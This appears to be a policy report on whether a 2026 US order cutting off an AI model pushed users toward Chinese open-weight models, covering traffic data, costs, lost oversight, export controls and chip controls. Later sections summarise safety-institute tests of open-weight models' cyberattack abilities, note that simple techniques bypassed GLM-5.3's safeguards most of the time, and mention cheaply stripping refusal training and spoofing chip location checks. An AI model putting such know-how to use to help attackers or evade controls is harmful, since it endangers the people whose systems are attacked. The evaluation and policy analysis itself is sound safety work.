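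The zeros in the GLM row are wrong. The post's own daily figures show an older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or about 1.8% of the first week's total. The weekly shares match the traffic of GLM-5.2 alone, so the post apparently left out the older model. With both models counted, GLM's share rose from 1.8% in the first week to about 7.2% in the last, a gain of 5.4 points instead of 6.7. The combined share of Chinese models would have fallen slightly, from 68.6% to 66.3%.

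There are other reasons not to rely on small differences. The post's figures cover only the text that users sent to the models, whereas OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) also includes the text that the models send back. Suppliers divide text into tokens differently, so their token counts are not directly comparable, as OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models* warns. The shares of the eight suppliers in the table also add up to 99.8% in the first week, which leaves almost nothing for xAI, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, so the total probably missed some traffic.

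### The days between the order and GLM-5.2

*Quantitative Analysis* stresses that GLM-5.2 came out a day after the ban, but also gives the release date as June 16, four days after it. Both dates have some basis. Z.ai began rolling out the model on June 13, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. Outside developers could send requests to it from June 16, the date given in OpenRouter's *Z.ai* (2026), and the blog post dates the release of the weights to June 17.

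Z.ai might have brought its launch forward by a few days to exploit the order, but training and testing a large model takes much longer than that, so the model would have come out that summer anyway. Comparing early June with late June therefore measures the combined effect of the loss of an American model and the arrival of a much better Chinese one.

The gap between the shutdown of Fable 5 and the launch of GLM-5.2 allows a crude test. GLM-5.1 was already on OpenRouter when Fable 5 went offline on the evening of Friday, June 12. If the order itself had sent developers looking for a Chinese open-weight model, some of them should have tried GLM-5.1 at once. Instead, its traffic stayed below its usual 63 billion tokens a day, at 42 billion on Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday. On Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 launched, GLM-5.1's traffic jumped to 231 billion tokens, and on Wednesday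 it reached 345 billion. By the end of the week the new model had replaced it. The blog post could not establish whether developers had tried the older model by hand or their software had rerouted requests automatically.

So the rush to GLM began with a product launch and not with the order. But three days, two of them on a weekend, aren't enough to rule out a delayed reaction, because companies take longer than a weekend to approve a new supplier. GLM-5.1 was also a weak substitute for the best coding model on the market.

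Users also hadn't lost much yet. The web-hosting company Vercel runs a gateway for production software, similar to OpenRouter. In its first four days on the gateway, Fable 5 reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Forrester's *Total Recall* found that most enterprises had not yet built meaningful integrations with Fable 5. A company that had spent a year building on the model would probably have reacted more strongly.

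### A small and unusual market

OpenRouter gets a lot of attention because it publishes its data, but it handles a small part of the AI business. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that its revenue was running at $140 million a year in July 2026, from a fee of about 5% on what customers spend. That implies customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through it across all suppliers. In the same month, Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $65 billion a year.

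OpenRouter's customers also come there to compare models and can switch with little effort, unlike a bank with a negotiated contract and a year of staff training. Fear of a cut-off and sensitivity to price should therefore both affect usage faster on OpenRouter than elsewhere.

The more serious problem is that a marketplace's data exclude users who leave it completely. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, from the Mozilla.ai blog, points out that OpenRouter's data miss every model that people run on their own machines, and these users have moved furthest from anybody's oversight. Counting everyone who uses an open-weight model can also overstate how many are beyond a provider's control. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that many users of Chinese models reach them through hosting companies, which keep the data in the United States.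 These companies can still refuse a startup's requests, but the startup has much less to fear from a refusal because another host can offer the same model.

### A rise that started earlier

The shift toward Chinese models on OpenRouter was well under way before Fable 5 was publicly known. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, calculates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of January 19, 2026, and 23% in the week of July 20. In the table above, the combined share of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI was already down to 33% in the first week of June, before the order. The two calculations use different methods and the table leaves out xAI, but most of the decline clearly came before June 12.

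Other traffic counts fit this timing. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* relays a CNBC report that Chinese models had held more than 30% of traffic in every week since February 8 and had peaked at 46%, up from an average of 11% the year before. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) put them at 52% of the traffic it tracked in mid-April and reported that Anthropic's share had fallen from about 25% to 12% over the preceding twelve months. The levels differ because each count covers a different set of models, but both show traffic shifting toward Chinese models.

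American companies were losing share of a fast-growing market, but by Taboga's figures their weekly traffic still nearly tripled between January and July, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens. Most of the growth in open-weight models came from new use, or from use that grew faster than the rest, rather than from customers leaving American suppliers. This matters for safety because the formula for the net gain from a switch counted users who leave an overseen system, and someone who starts using AI on DeepSeek because it costs almost nothing was never on one.

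Vercel's gateway shows the same sequence more sharply. DeepSeek's share of its tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). The share reached 22.6% in June, the month of the order, and about a quarter in July. The biggest jump came before the order and growth slowed after it, whereas a scare in mid-June would have produced the opposite pattern.

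The rise also continued after Anthropic restored Fable 5. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, published after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July, reports that American businesses were sending about 60% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models. Asplund puts the figure for all users at a little over half. Americans therefore seem at least as keen to switch as everyone else. If fear of the US government were the main motive, they should be the slowest to switch, since the order was written to cut off foreigners.

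### What users say about price

Companies that have switched to open-weight models mostly cite cost. An OpenRouter employee told CNBC that Chinese open-weight models were 60 to 90% cheaper. Flo Crivello moved all of his startup Lindy's traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and said the change saved millions. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, the head of Kong, which sells software for managing AI traffic, says flagship models are "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer compares using them for everyday work to driving a Ferrari to the supermarket.

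List prices exaggerate the saving, because some cheap models use many more tokens to reach an answer. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens on a task for which GPT-5.5 needs 16,000. The cost of finishing the same work is a fairer comparison. Taboga reports that running a standard set of evaluations cost $712 on GLM-5.2, $3,443 on GPT-5.6 Sol, $3,753 on Opus 4.8 and $5,631 on Fable 5. GLM-5.2 was still 81% cheaper than Opus 4.8 and 87% cheaper than Fable 5.

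A saving of this size can easily outweigh the risk of losing access. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on Opus 4.8 and could do the same work on GLM-5.2 for 81% less. It would save about $970,000 a year. A 5% yearly chance of losing access would matter as much only if a cut-off cost the company more than $19 million. Some companies face losses that large, but for most, the lower price is reason enough to switch if the cheaper model is good enough.

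Open-weight models often aren't good enough, which is why their lower prices haven't drawn all users away from the American labs. In June they handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but received less than 4% of the spending. Anthropic handled 32% of the tokens and received 61% of the spending, and its lead was largest in work where mistakes are serious, such as coding. For a long time, open-weight models and Anthropic's models served almost separate markets. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and Opus were never competing, and that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are the first open-weight models to win a meaningful share of the demanding work. Open-weight models' share of spending more than doubled in July, to 8.6%. If they keep closing the gap, revocation risk could matter more than it did in June, because a smaller risk would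 be enough to make users leave a hosted model with a smaller lead.

Buyers also say they want control, which is harder to separate from fear of a cut-off. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) lists lower prices, the chance to adapt a model, and the assurance that a supplier won't train competing products on a customer's data. A company that wants "control" may be concerned about its data, its budget or the Commerce Department cutting off its access.

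### After Fable 5 came back

In July, Fable 5's daily volume on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its level before the ban, which would be surprising if the order had frightened customers away for good. However, Vercel concludes that this work came from different customers, since nine in ten of the teams that used the model in July had not used it before.

One would expect this result from a model that had been on sale for only a few days, so it isn't good evidence of a lasting grudge. If 100 teams tried Fable 5 in June and all of them came back in July, nine in ten users would still be new if July's total were 1,000 teams. The useful number is the share of June teams that returned, which Vercel hasn't published.

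Spending followed a similar path. Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, then returned to 65% in July. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026), in the Financial Times, reports that the company's revenue growth also slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. Annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Some of the share Anthropic lost in June may have gone to OpenAI, which is also American and within reach of the government that issued the order. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, based on card payments, shows Anthropic retaking the lead from OpenAI in July.

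The payments company Ramp has perhaps the best data on ordinary businesses, because it can see what tens of thousands of American companies pay for. In June the share of them paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 points to 42.4%, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. It was 43.5% in July and 43.8% in August. Ramp also tracks payments to model-serving platforms, which give access to open-weight models. Among companies that spend on AI, 4.5% paid for such a platform in January, 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August. The share grew by about a quarter of a point a month before the order and only slightly faster, by 0.3 points a month, after it. These platforms offer closed models too, so the share of companies using open-weight models through them is probably lower, as Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* acknowledges.

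Fable 5 probably sold less well than Anthropic had hoped. In its first month back, it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from the company and 11.4% of what they spent. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* attributes this to the price, which was twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and adds that companies buying AI for the first time were still choosing American suppliers. Analysts and investors who spoke to Hammond also said political uncertainty mattered less than price and performance. But Ramp's chief economist told Hammond that data retention rules imposed by the Trump administration had also held back adoption.

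Ramp's data covers only American companies, which limits what we can learn from it about fear of being cut off. A German manufacturer or an Indian bank has much more reason to worry about the next order than a dental practice in Ohio, but there is no equally good monthly record of what foreign companies pay for.

### Fear of a cut-off among business users

The evidence for Europe is mainly interviews. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* appeared while the models were still offline, when anxiety was presumably highest. Tim Pfaelzer, who runs the European business of the data company Veeam, told Raconteur that most companies there choose an AI supplier on performance and value for money. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, broadly agreed, but saw more concern among companies with valuable trade secrets and in industries of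 geopolitical importance. He thought such concern was probably a major consideration when ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, bought a stake in the French AI company Mistral. Pfaelzer also saw a danger that companies worried about dependence might put off adopting new technology altogether.

Large European companies seem to be hedging. Siemens uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen alongside American and European models, and Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. Neither company is known to have chosen this mix because of the June order, and there are good commercial reasons for using several suppliers anyway. *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy*, from Gartner, a research firm that many technology managers follow, advised companies to hedge rather than leave their current providers, by funding at least a minimal backup and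 preparing to switch quickly in a crisis.

Many companies already have the means to switch models. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites a finding by the investment firm a16z that 81% of enterprises use three or more families of models. Yet 71% of the 1,000 executives in an IBM survey, described in *IBM reveals 71% of firms can't switch AI vendors*, said changing their main supplier would be difficult. Both can be true because having an account with a second supplier is much easier than moving a working system to it. GLM-5.2's first two weeks on Vercel's gateway also look like hedging or curiosity, because the number of customers trying it grew far faster than the number of tokens they sent.

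None of these surveys separates fear of a cut-off from concern about cost. IBM's comes closest. Its respondents reported an average of six AI disruptions in two years, but that figure includes disruptions caused by price increases. A better survey would ask companies that had added an open-weight model whether they would have done so if it cost the same as their existing one, and whether they would go back if their old supplier guaranteed access. Without such answers, the case against fear as a major motive rests on timing and on statements from a fairly small number of executives and analysts.

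### Earlier cut-offs in China

Chinese users have been losing access to American AI for longer. OpenAI never officially offered its services in China, but developers there used its models through its programming interface until OpenAI began blocking them in July 2024. Some business customers could still use the models through Microsoft's cloud. Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) competed for the rest by offering free usage and help moving their software. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by Chinese companies. Z.ai again courted the customers who had lost access.

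There is no good public count of where these customers went. The closest evidence concerns software developers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) studied forks of language-model projects on GitHub around major American policy announcements, mostly export controls on chips. A fork is a personal copy of a public software project that a developer makes to work on. Forks of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

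The pattern fits the idea that restrictions push people toward technology they can keep. But a fork suggests interest and doesn't show that anyone has stopped using a closed model. China's AI industry was also booming in those years for other reasons, and its government had promoted open development since at least 2015, before the chip controls. Jin and colleagues describe the result only as an association.

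Restrictions may increase the supply of open-weight models as well as the demand for them. Chinese labs that couldn't buy the best chips put more effort into efficient models, and several began publishing their weights more freely. GLM-5.2 came from a company on an American blacklist and was reportedly trained entirely on Huawei chips. If earlier restrictions helped create it, they also gave customers everywhere a better alternative to Claude in June 2026, including customers who had never worried about losing access. The June data can't capture this effect, because it takes years to build up and wouldn't appear as a jump in a weekly chart.

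In the Chinese cases, unlike the June order, customers had no choice about staying. These cases therefore show where people go after a cut-off, but very little about how many leave because they fear one. Most of those who moved to Baidu or Alibaba presumably ended up on another hosted model, which Chinese authorities oversee. Washington loses influence through such a move, but someone can still monitor or stop the use.

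Some users didn't leave. Taboga reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold some 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation remains contested, and it concerns rival labs allegedly copying a model rather than ordinary customers. But if it is accurate, the users with the strongest motive to leave used false accounts to stay on a system Anthropic oversees, and Anthropic eventually found them.

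### The argument that restriction moves risk elsewhere

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, made the general case for displacement in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, published two months before the June order. He argues that when governments severely restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, some people use forbidden tools in secret, others become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, and others turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. As a result, hardly anyone can audit activity that was previously at least partly auditable.

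How many users leave therefore depends on the alternative. If a government restricts some models but provides subsidized, monitored cloud services, Gomes expects more people to stay where auditors can see them, though those who want to avoid oversight will still leave. He would prefer to allow the wide distribution of weights and put the safeguards into the chips that run them.

The logic is sound, but the evidence is weaker than Gomes suggests. He begins with chip smuggling, including a network that American prosecutors broke up after it had moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. The smuggling proves that some buyers will break the law to get around a restriction, but not that they would otherwise have done the same work on an overseen system. Nor does it prove that the controls failed overall, since the known sales were small next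 to Nvidia's revenue, which was $44 billion in a single quarter of that period.

He also points to the growth of Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and to programs that let people run small models on a home computer. Both developments make it easier to stop using an overseen system. But they happened while most of the world had free access to ChatGPT and its rivals, so restriction can't be the main cause.

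His third piece of evidence is closer to the mechanism. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had proof that employees were using public AI tools that their organization had prohibited. This looks like a ban without an adequate substitute, and the employer can no longer see what its staff are doing. But the figure combines suspected and proven use, and there is no comparison with companies that offered an approved tool. Many of the prohibited tools were also probably hosted services such as ChatGPT, whose developers can still monitor use and close accounts when the employer cannot.

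The small response to the June order is consistent with Gomes's argument. Users who lost Fable 5 still had other hosted and overseen models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Google's models, so the order resembled his milder case of restriction with alternatives, in which he expects most people to stay. The severe case would be an order that cut foreigners off from every leading American model at once and for a long time. China's experience comes closest, but customers there could turn to large domestic companies. Most countries lack such companies, so their users would have to choose between a Chinese service and a model they run themselves.

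## What can still be stopped after model weights are published

After a company switches from Claude to an open-weight model, the model's developer can't end its access. But the company may still depend on a hosting firm, a download site, newer versions of the model and a supply of powerful chips. Different organizations control these, and governments can put pressure on most of them.

### What oversight loses when a user moves

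*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stresses that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the controls described earlier. A hosting company can restore some of them for its own customers, so a user can lose some oversight by moving to a hosted model and the rest by later running the model on their own hardware.

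| Control | Closed model hosted by its developer | Open-weight model at a hosting company | User's own copy on its own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for misuse | Developer | Hosting company, for its own customers | Nobody outside |
| Closing an account | Developer | Hosting company, but the user can try another | Nobody outside |
| Improving safeguards | Developer, for everyone | Hosting company, for its own customers | The user, if willing |
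| Withdrawing the model | Developer | Each hosting company separately | Nobody outside |

The last column doesn't always mean that nobody is monitoring how the model is used. A bank that runs its own copy can monitor its staff and probably will. Nobody monitors an attacker who runs a copy, and the model's own safeguards are little help, because anyone who has the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

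The same loss of control also benefits honest users. According to UK AISI, one benefit of open weights is that they give users a dependable base that the provider cannot change or retire.

### Copies, licenses and download sites

Nobody can recall a downloaded copy of a model, and often nobody can find it. The House committees compare Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. An inspector can see a radio on a tower, but a model is harder to trace because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy. The last buyer may not know where the model came from.

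The license is the developer's one remaining legal hold on these copies. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that drew so many users in June, under the MIT license, which lets people do almost anything with the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom license, as TechInformed reports, and the House committees found that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer can enforce such terms against the users who worry regulators least, such as an airline or a bank, but has little chance of enforcing them against an anonymous criminal.

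Download sites can remove a model voluntarily or under a government order. This stops some new users, but existing copies remain, and anyone who has one can post it elsewhere. An article in Tech Policy Press quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng as saying that published weights are "shared globally in minutes" and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The article disagrees, arguing that if governments are going to review models for safety, they need some way to restrict the ones that fail, including open-weight ones.

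Peng exaggerates the speed, at least for ordinary users. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and GLM-5.3 has 320 billion. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common, the files would take up about 1.4 terabytes and 160 gigabytes. Over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, Kimi K3 would take 31 hours to download and GLM-5.3 three and a half. Removing a model from the main sites would therefore put off some casual users, especially if the remaining copies were slow or came from strangers, but it would hardly hinder an organized group.

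### Companies that host open-weight models

Hosting companies have more power over users than download sites do, because their customers need them every day. A model the size of Kimi K3 is too large for most firms to run themselves, so they rent access from a host. The host can log requests, filter answers and close accounts, much as Anthropic can. A government can also order every host in its territory to drop a model, which would feel similar to the June order for local customers.

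Those customers could then take the same model to a host abroad, which Fable 5's customers could not do. A European firm that uses a Chinese model through an American host is still exposed to American law, but it would lose much less from a cut-off. In the earlier formula, switching to such a model reduces L, the loss from a cut-off, more than p, the chance of one.

Hosts can also catch attackers who use their services. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for AI-driven security testing, powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker sent requests to DeepSeek or another host, that company could have closed the account once it recognized the attack, but if the attacker ran a private copy, the banks had only their own defenses.

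American officials can also target developers through the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which American companies may not export controlled goods without a license. In July, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the Trump administration seemed certain to add more Chinese technology companies. A listing makes it harder for a developer to buy American technology, but it doesn't by itself forbid anyone to download the developer's models. Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

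### How capable Kimi K3 was before its weights came out

Whether these gaps matter depends on what an attacker could do with a copy of the weights. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly after Moonshot launched it on July 16, while only Moonshot had the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for publishing them.

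The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. The lower steps are reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The next steps are reading and writing memory the model should not be able to access, then taking control of what the program does. The top step is running any code the model chooses on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks. Kimi K3 never reached the top step, which the best closed models reached on about half the tasks.

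The second test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attacker starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven of ten.

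One success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. But an attacker with a private copy can keep trying. If the rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path deliberately built in for the attacker to follow. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

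Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the American closed models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. The stronger closed models often refuse to help an attacker, while the weaker Kimi K3 helps, so the practical gap between them is narrower than the gap in their scores.

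### Newer models and a gap of about half a year

Kimi K3 held the open-weight record for only a few weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

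Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers also found a large advance. In a September 17 assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 30 that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

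Open-weight models don't seem to have caught up with closed ones. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models it tested through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The two estimates use different tests, so comparing them doesn't show whether the gap has changed since the summer.

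The delay before anyone can download a comparable model has stayed at around half a year, but the models that become available are more capable. In 2025, they could help a hacker with parts of the job. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and by September anyone could download a model comparable to it in at least one of the abilities that had worried Anthropic.

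It is also cheap to use. UK AISI estimates that a full attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with either of two older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

### The next release

A developer has the most control just before it publishes a model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on August 14, Z.ai announced it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai used the time to test the model with selected security partners and strengthen its controls. The safeguards still failed most of Anthropic's tests a month later, so the delay seems to have given defenders a little time without making the model much harder to misuse.

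A developer can also stop publishing new weights altogether. Users would keep the models they had, but those models would fall behind. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the alternative to a hosted model is worth 90 when new open-weight models stop appearing, and 80 a year later because hosted models have improved. The revocation risk at which the user leaves the hosted model then rises from 5% to 10%. The decline might not matter for years in everyday work, but it could matter within months in cyber defense, where attackers keep getting better tools.

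Free models can create dependence too. A writer in Lawfare compares China's open-weight models with the cheap telecom equipment it supplied to poorer countries twenty years ago. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. A model is easier to replace than a phone network, but a ministry that builds its services around one family of models will still want the next version.

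### China's draft export controls

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing has more say than any other government over whether new ones are released. In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compares the idea with the American order against Anthropic and attributes both to concern about hacking.

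Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had been predicting a crackdown since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. Chinese companies had kept publishing model weights, and Moonshot and Z.ai both released more within two months of the July meetings.

On October 16, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. Across all fields, the draft contains 14 bans and 26 restrictions, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defense, core government work or critical infrastructure. The draft would also ban the export of technology for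 generating malicious code, but only restrict technology for discovering software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Companies could still export restricted technology if they complied with the rules.

Washington's June order treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the Chinese ministries' draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through a programming interface. A Chinese company could therefore keep selling answers to foreigners from servers in China, but it would need permission to hand over the model itself.

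If Beijing adopts and enforces that rule for its best models, users who chose them to avoid an American cutoff would be offered a service that China could cut off instead. Chinese authorities could then monitor and stop foreign use, which they cannot do now. That could improve oversight in some cases, since a Chinese host could cut off a criminal gang, but a European government might not want its requests to pass through Chinese jurisdiction at all.

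It isn't clear how far the rule will reach. In *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), DIGITIMES expects it to affect the leading models, the ones that could replace Fable 5. Much will depend on whether officials treat posting weights on a public website as an export. Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, reports in *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) that the revision is routine and aimed at no particular country. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes a potential shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is showing that it can.

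Thorbecke's reading fits the evidence best, and it matters for displacement even if China never blocks a release. A company that keeps an open-weight model as insurance now has to consider what two governments might do. Before the draft appeared, Woodward and Rogoyski had already found the open-weight backup more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. The draft is another reason to follow their advice to store the weights.

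### The chips that run the models

Large models need a lot of memory close to the processor. At the compression assumed above, Kimi K3's weights would fill ten data center chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, leaving no room for the computation itself. GLM-5.3's would fit on two. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialized hardware while others run on a personal device. Control over chips therefore affects users of the largest models but has little effect on other users. It will affect fewer people as developers make smaller models more capable.

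Few organizations can cut off the computing power that models need. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run advanced AI. Governments can restrict chip sales, and cloud companies can refuse to rent chips out. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

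Chip-level controls would go further by building the restriction into the hardware. One kind checks a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer. A stronger kind stops the chip from working unless it regularly receives a new digital permission.

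Either method would help against smuggling. Neither reveals what a chip is computing, so an official who shut down a cluster could stop a hospital's scheduling system as easily as a cyberattack. Gomes, whose argument for displacement appeared earlier, would rather put safeguards into chips than restrict models. That would spare people who download weights for ordinary purposes, but it would let somebody shut off everything they run.

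Buyers can switch away from chips as well as models. In 2024 the Center for Data Innovation predicted that remote controls would make American chips less attractive. In May 2025 American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for location checks on exported AI chips. The bill was still only a proposal on July 31, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence of any. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20 anyway.

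This is weak evidence of what customers feared, because Beijing already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and the accusation served that goal. But it shows that a government can cite a switch nobody has built as a reason to reject a product. A company that moves from Claude to GLM-5.3 on American chips no longer uses an overseen system, but it still depends on hardware that Washington can restrict. If fear of a switch in the chip then drives the company to Huawei, Washington loses its ability to restrict that hardware too.

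### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

Most of these measures delay access rather than prevent it, so whether to use them depends partly on whom they would delay. American companies disagree sharply. In the summer of 2026, a group of them published an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging the United States to build a strong open ecosystem. The signatories argue that open weights keep customers from being locked into one provider and let them control their own data. They also concede that the original developer cannot control weights once they are released. Microsoft's version (2026) presents open weights as a foundation for "institutional sovereignty", much as open-source software was for earlier generations.

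Anthropic's researchers accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders but conclude that its lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned in August about open-weight models with cyber abilities near the state of the art. The companies in this debate all have a commercial interest in it. Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud can run anybody's model, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from models that customers cannot download.

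*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) frames the dispute around how quickly attackers and defenders can find substitutes for a model its developer withholds. Sophisticated attackers might steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. Defenders look for substitutes too, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software has fewer options than a spy agency. If attackers find substitutes faster, withholding the model delays defenders longer than the people it was meant to stop.

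In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, written λ. The chance that a group still lacks one after t years is

e^(−λt)

which is also the share of the model's usefulness that immediate release would add for that group at that date. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, an average wait of about 13 months, and at 0.70 for defenders, about 17 months. After one year, release would add 39% of the model's usefulness to the attackers and 50% to the defenders. On these two groups alone, release looks good.

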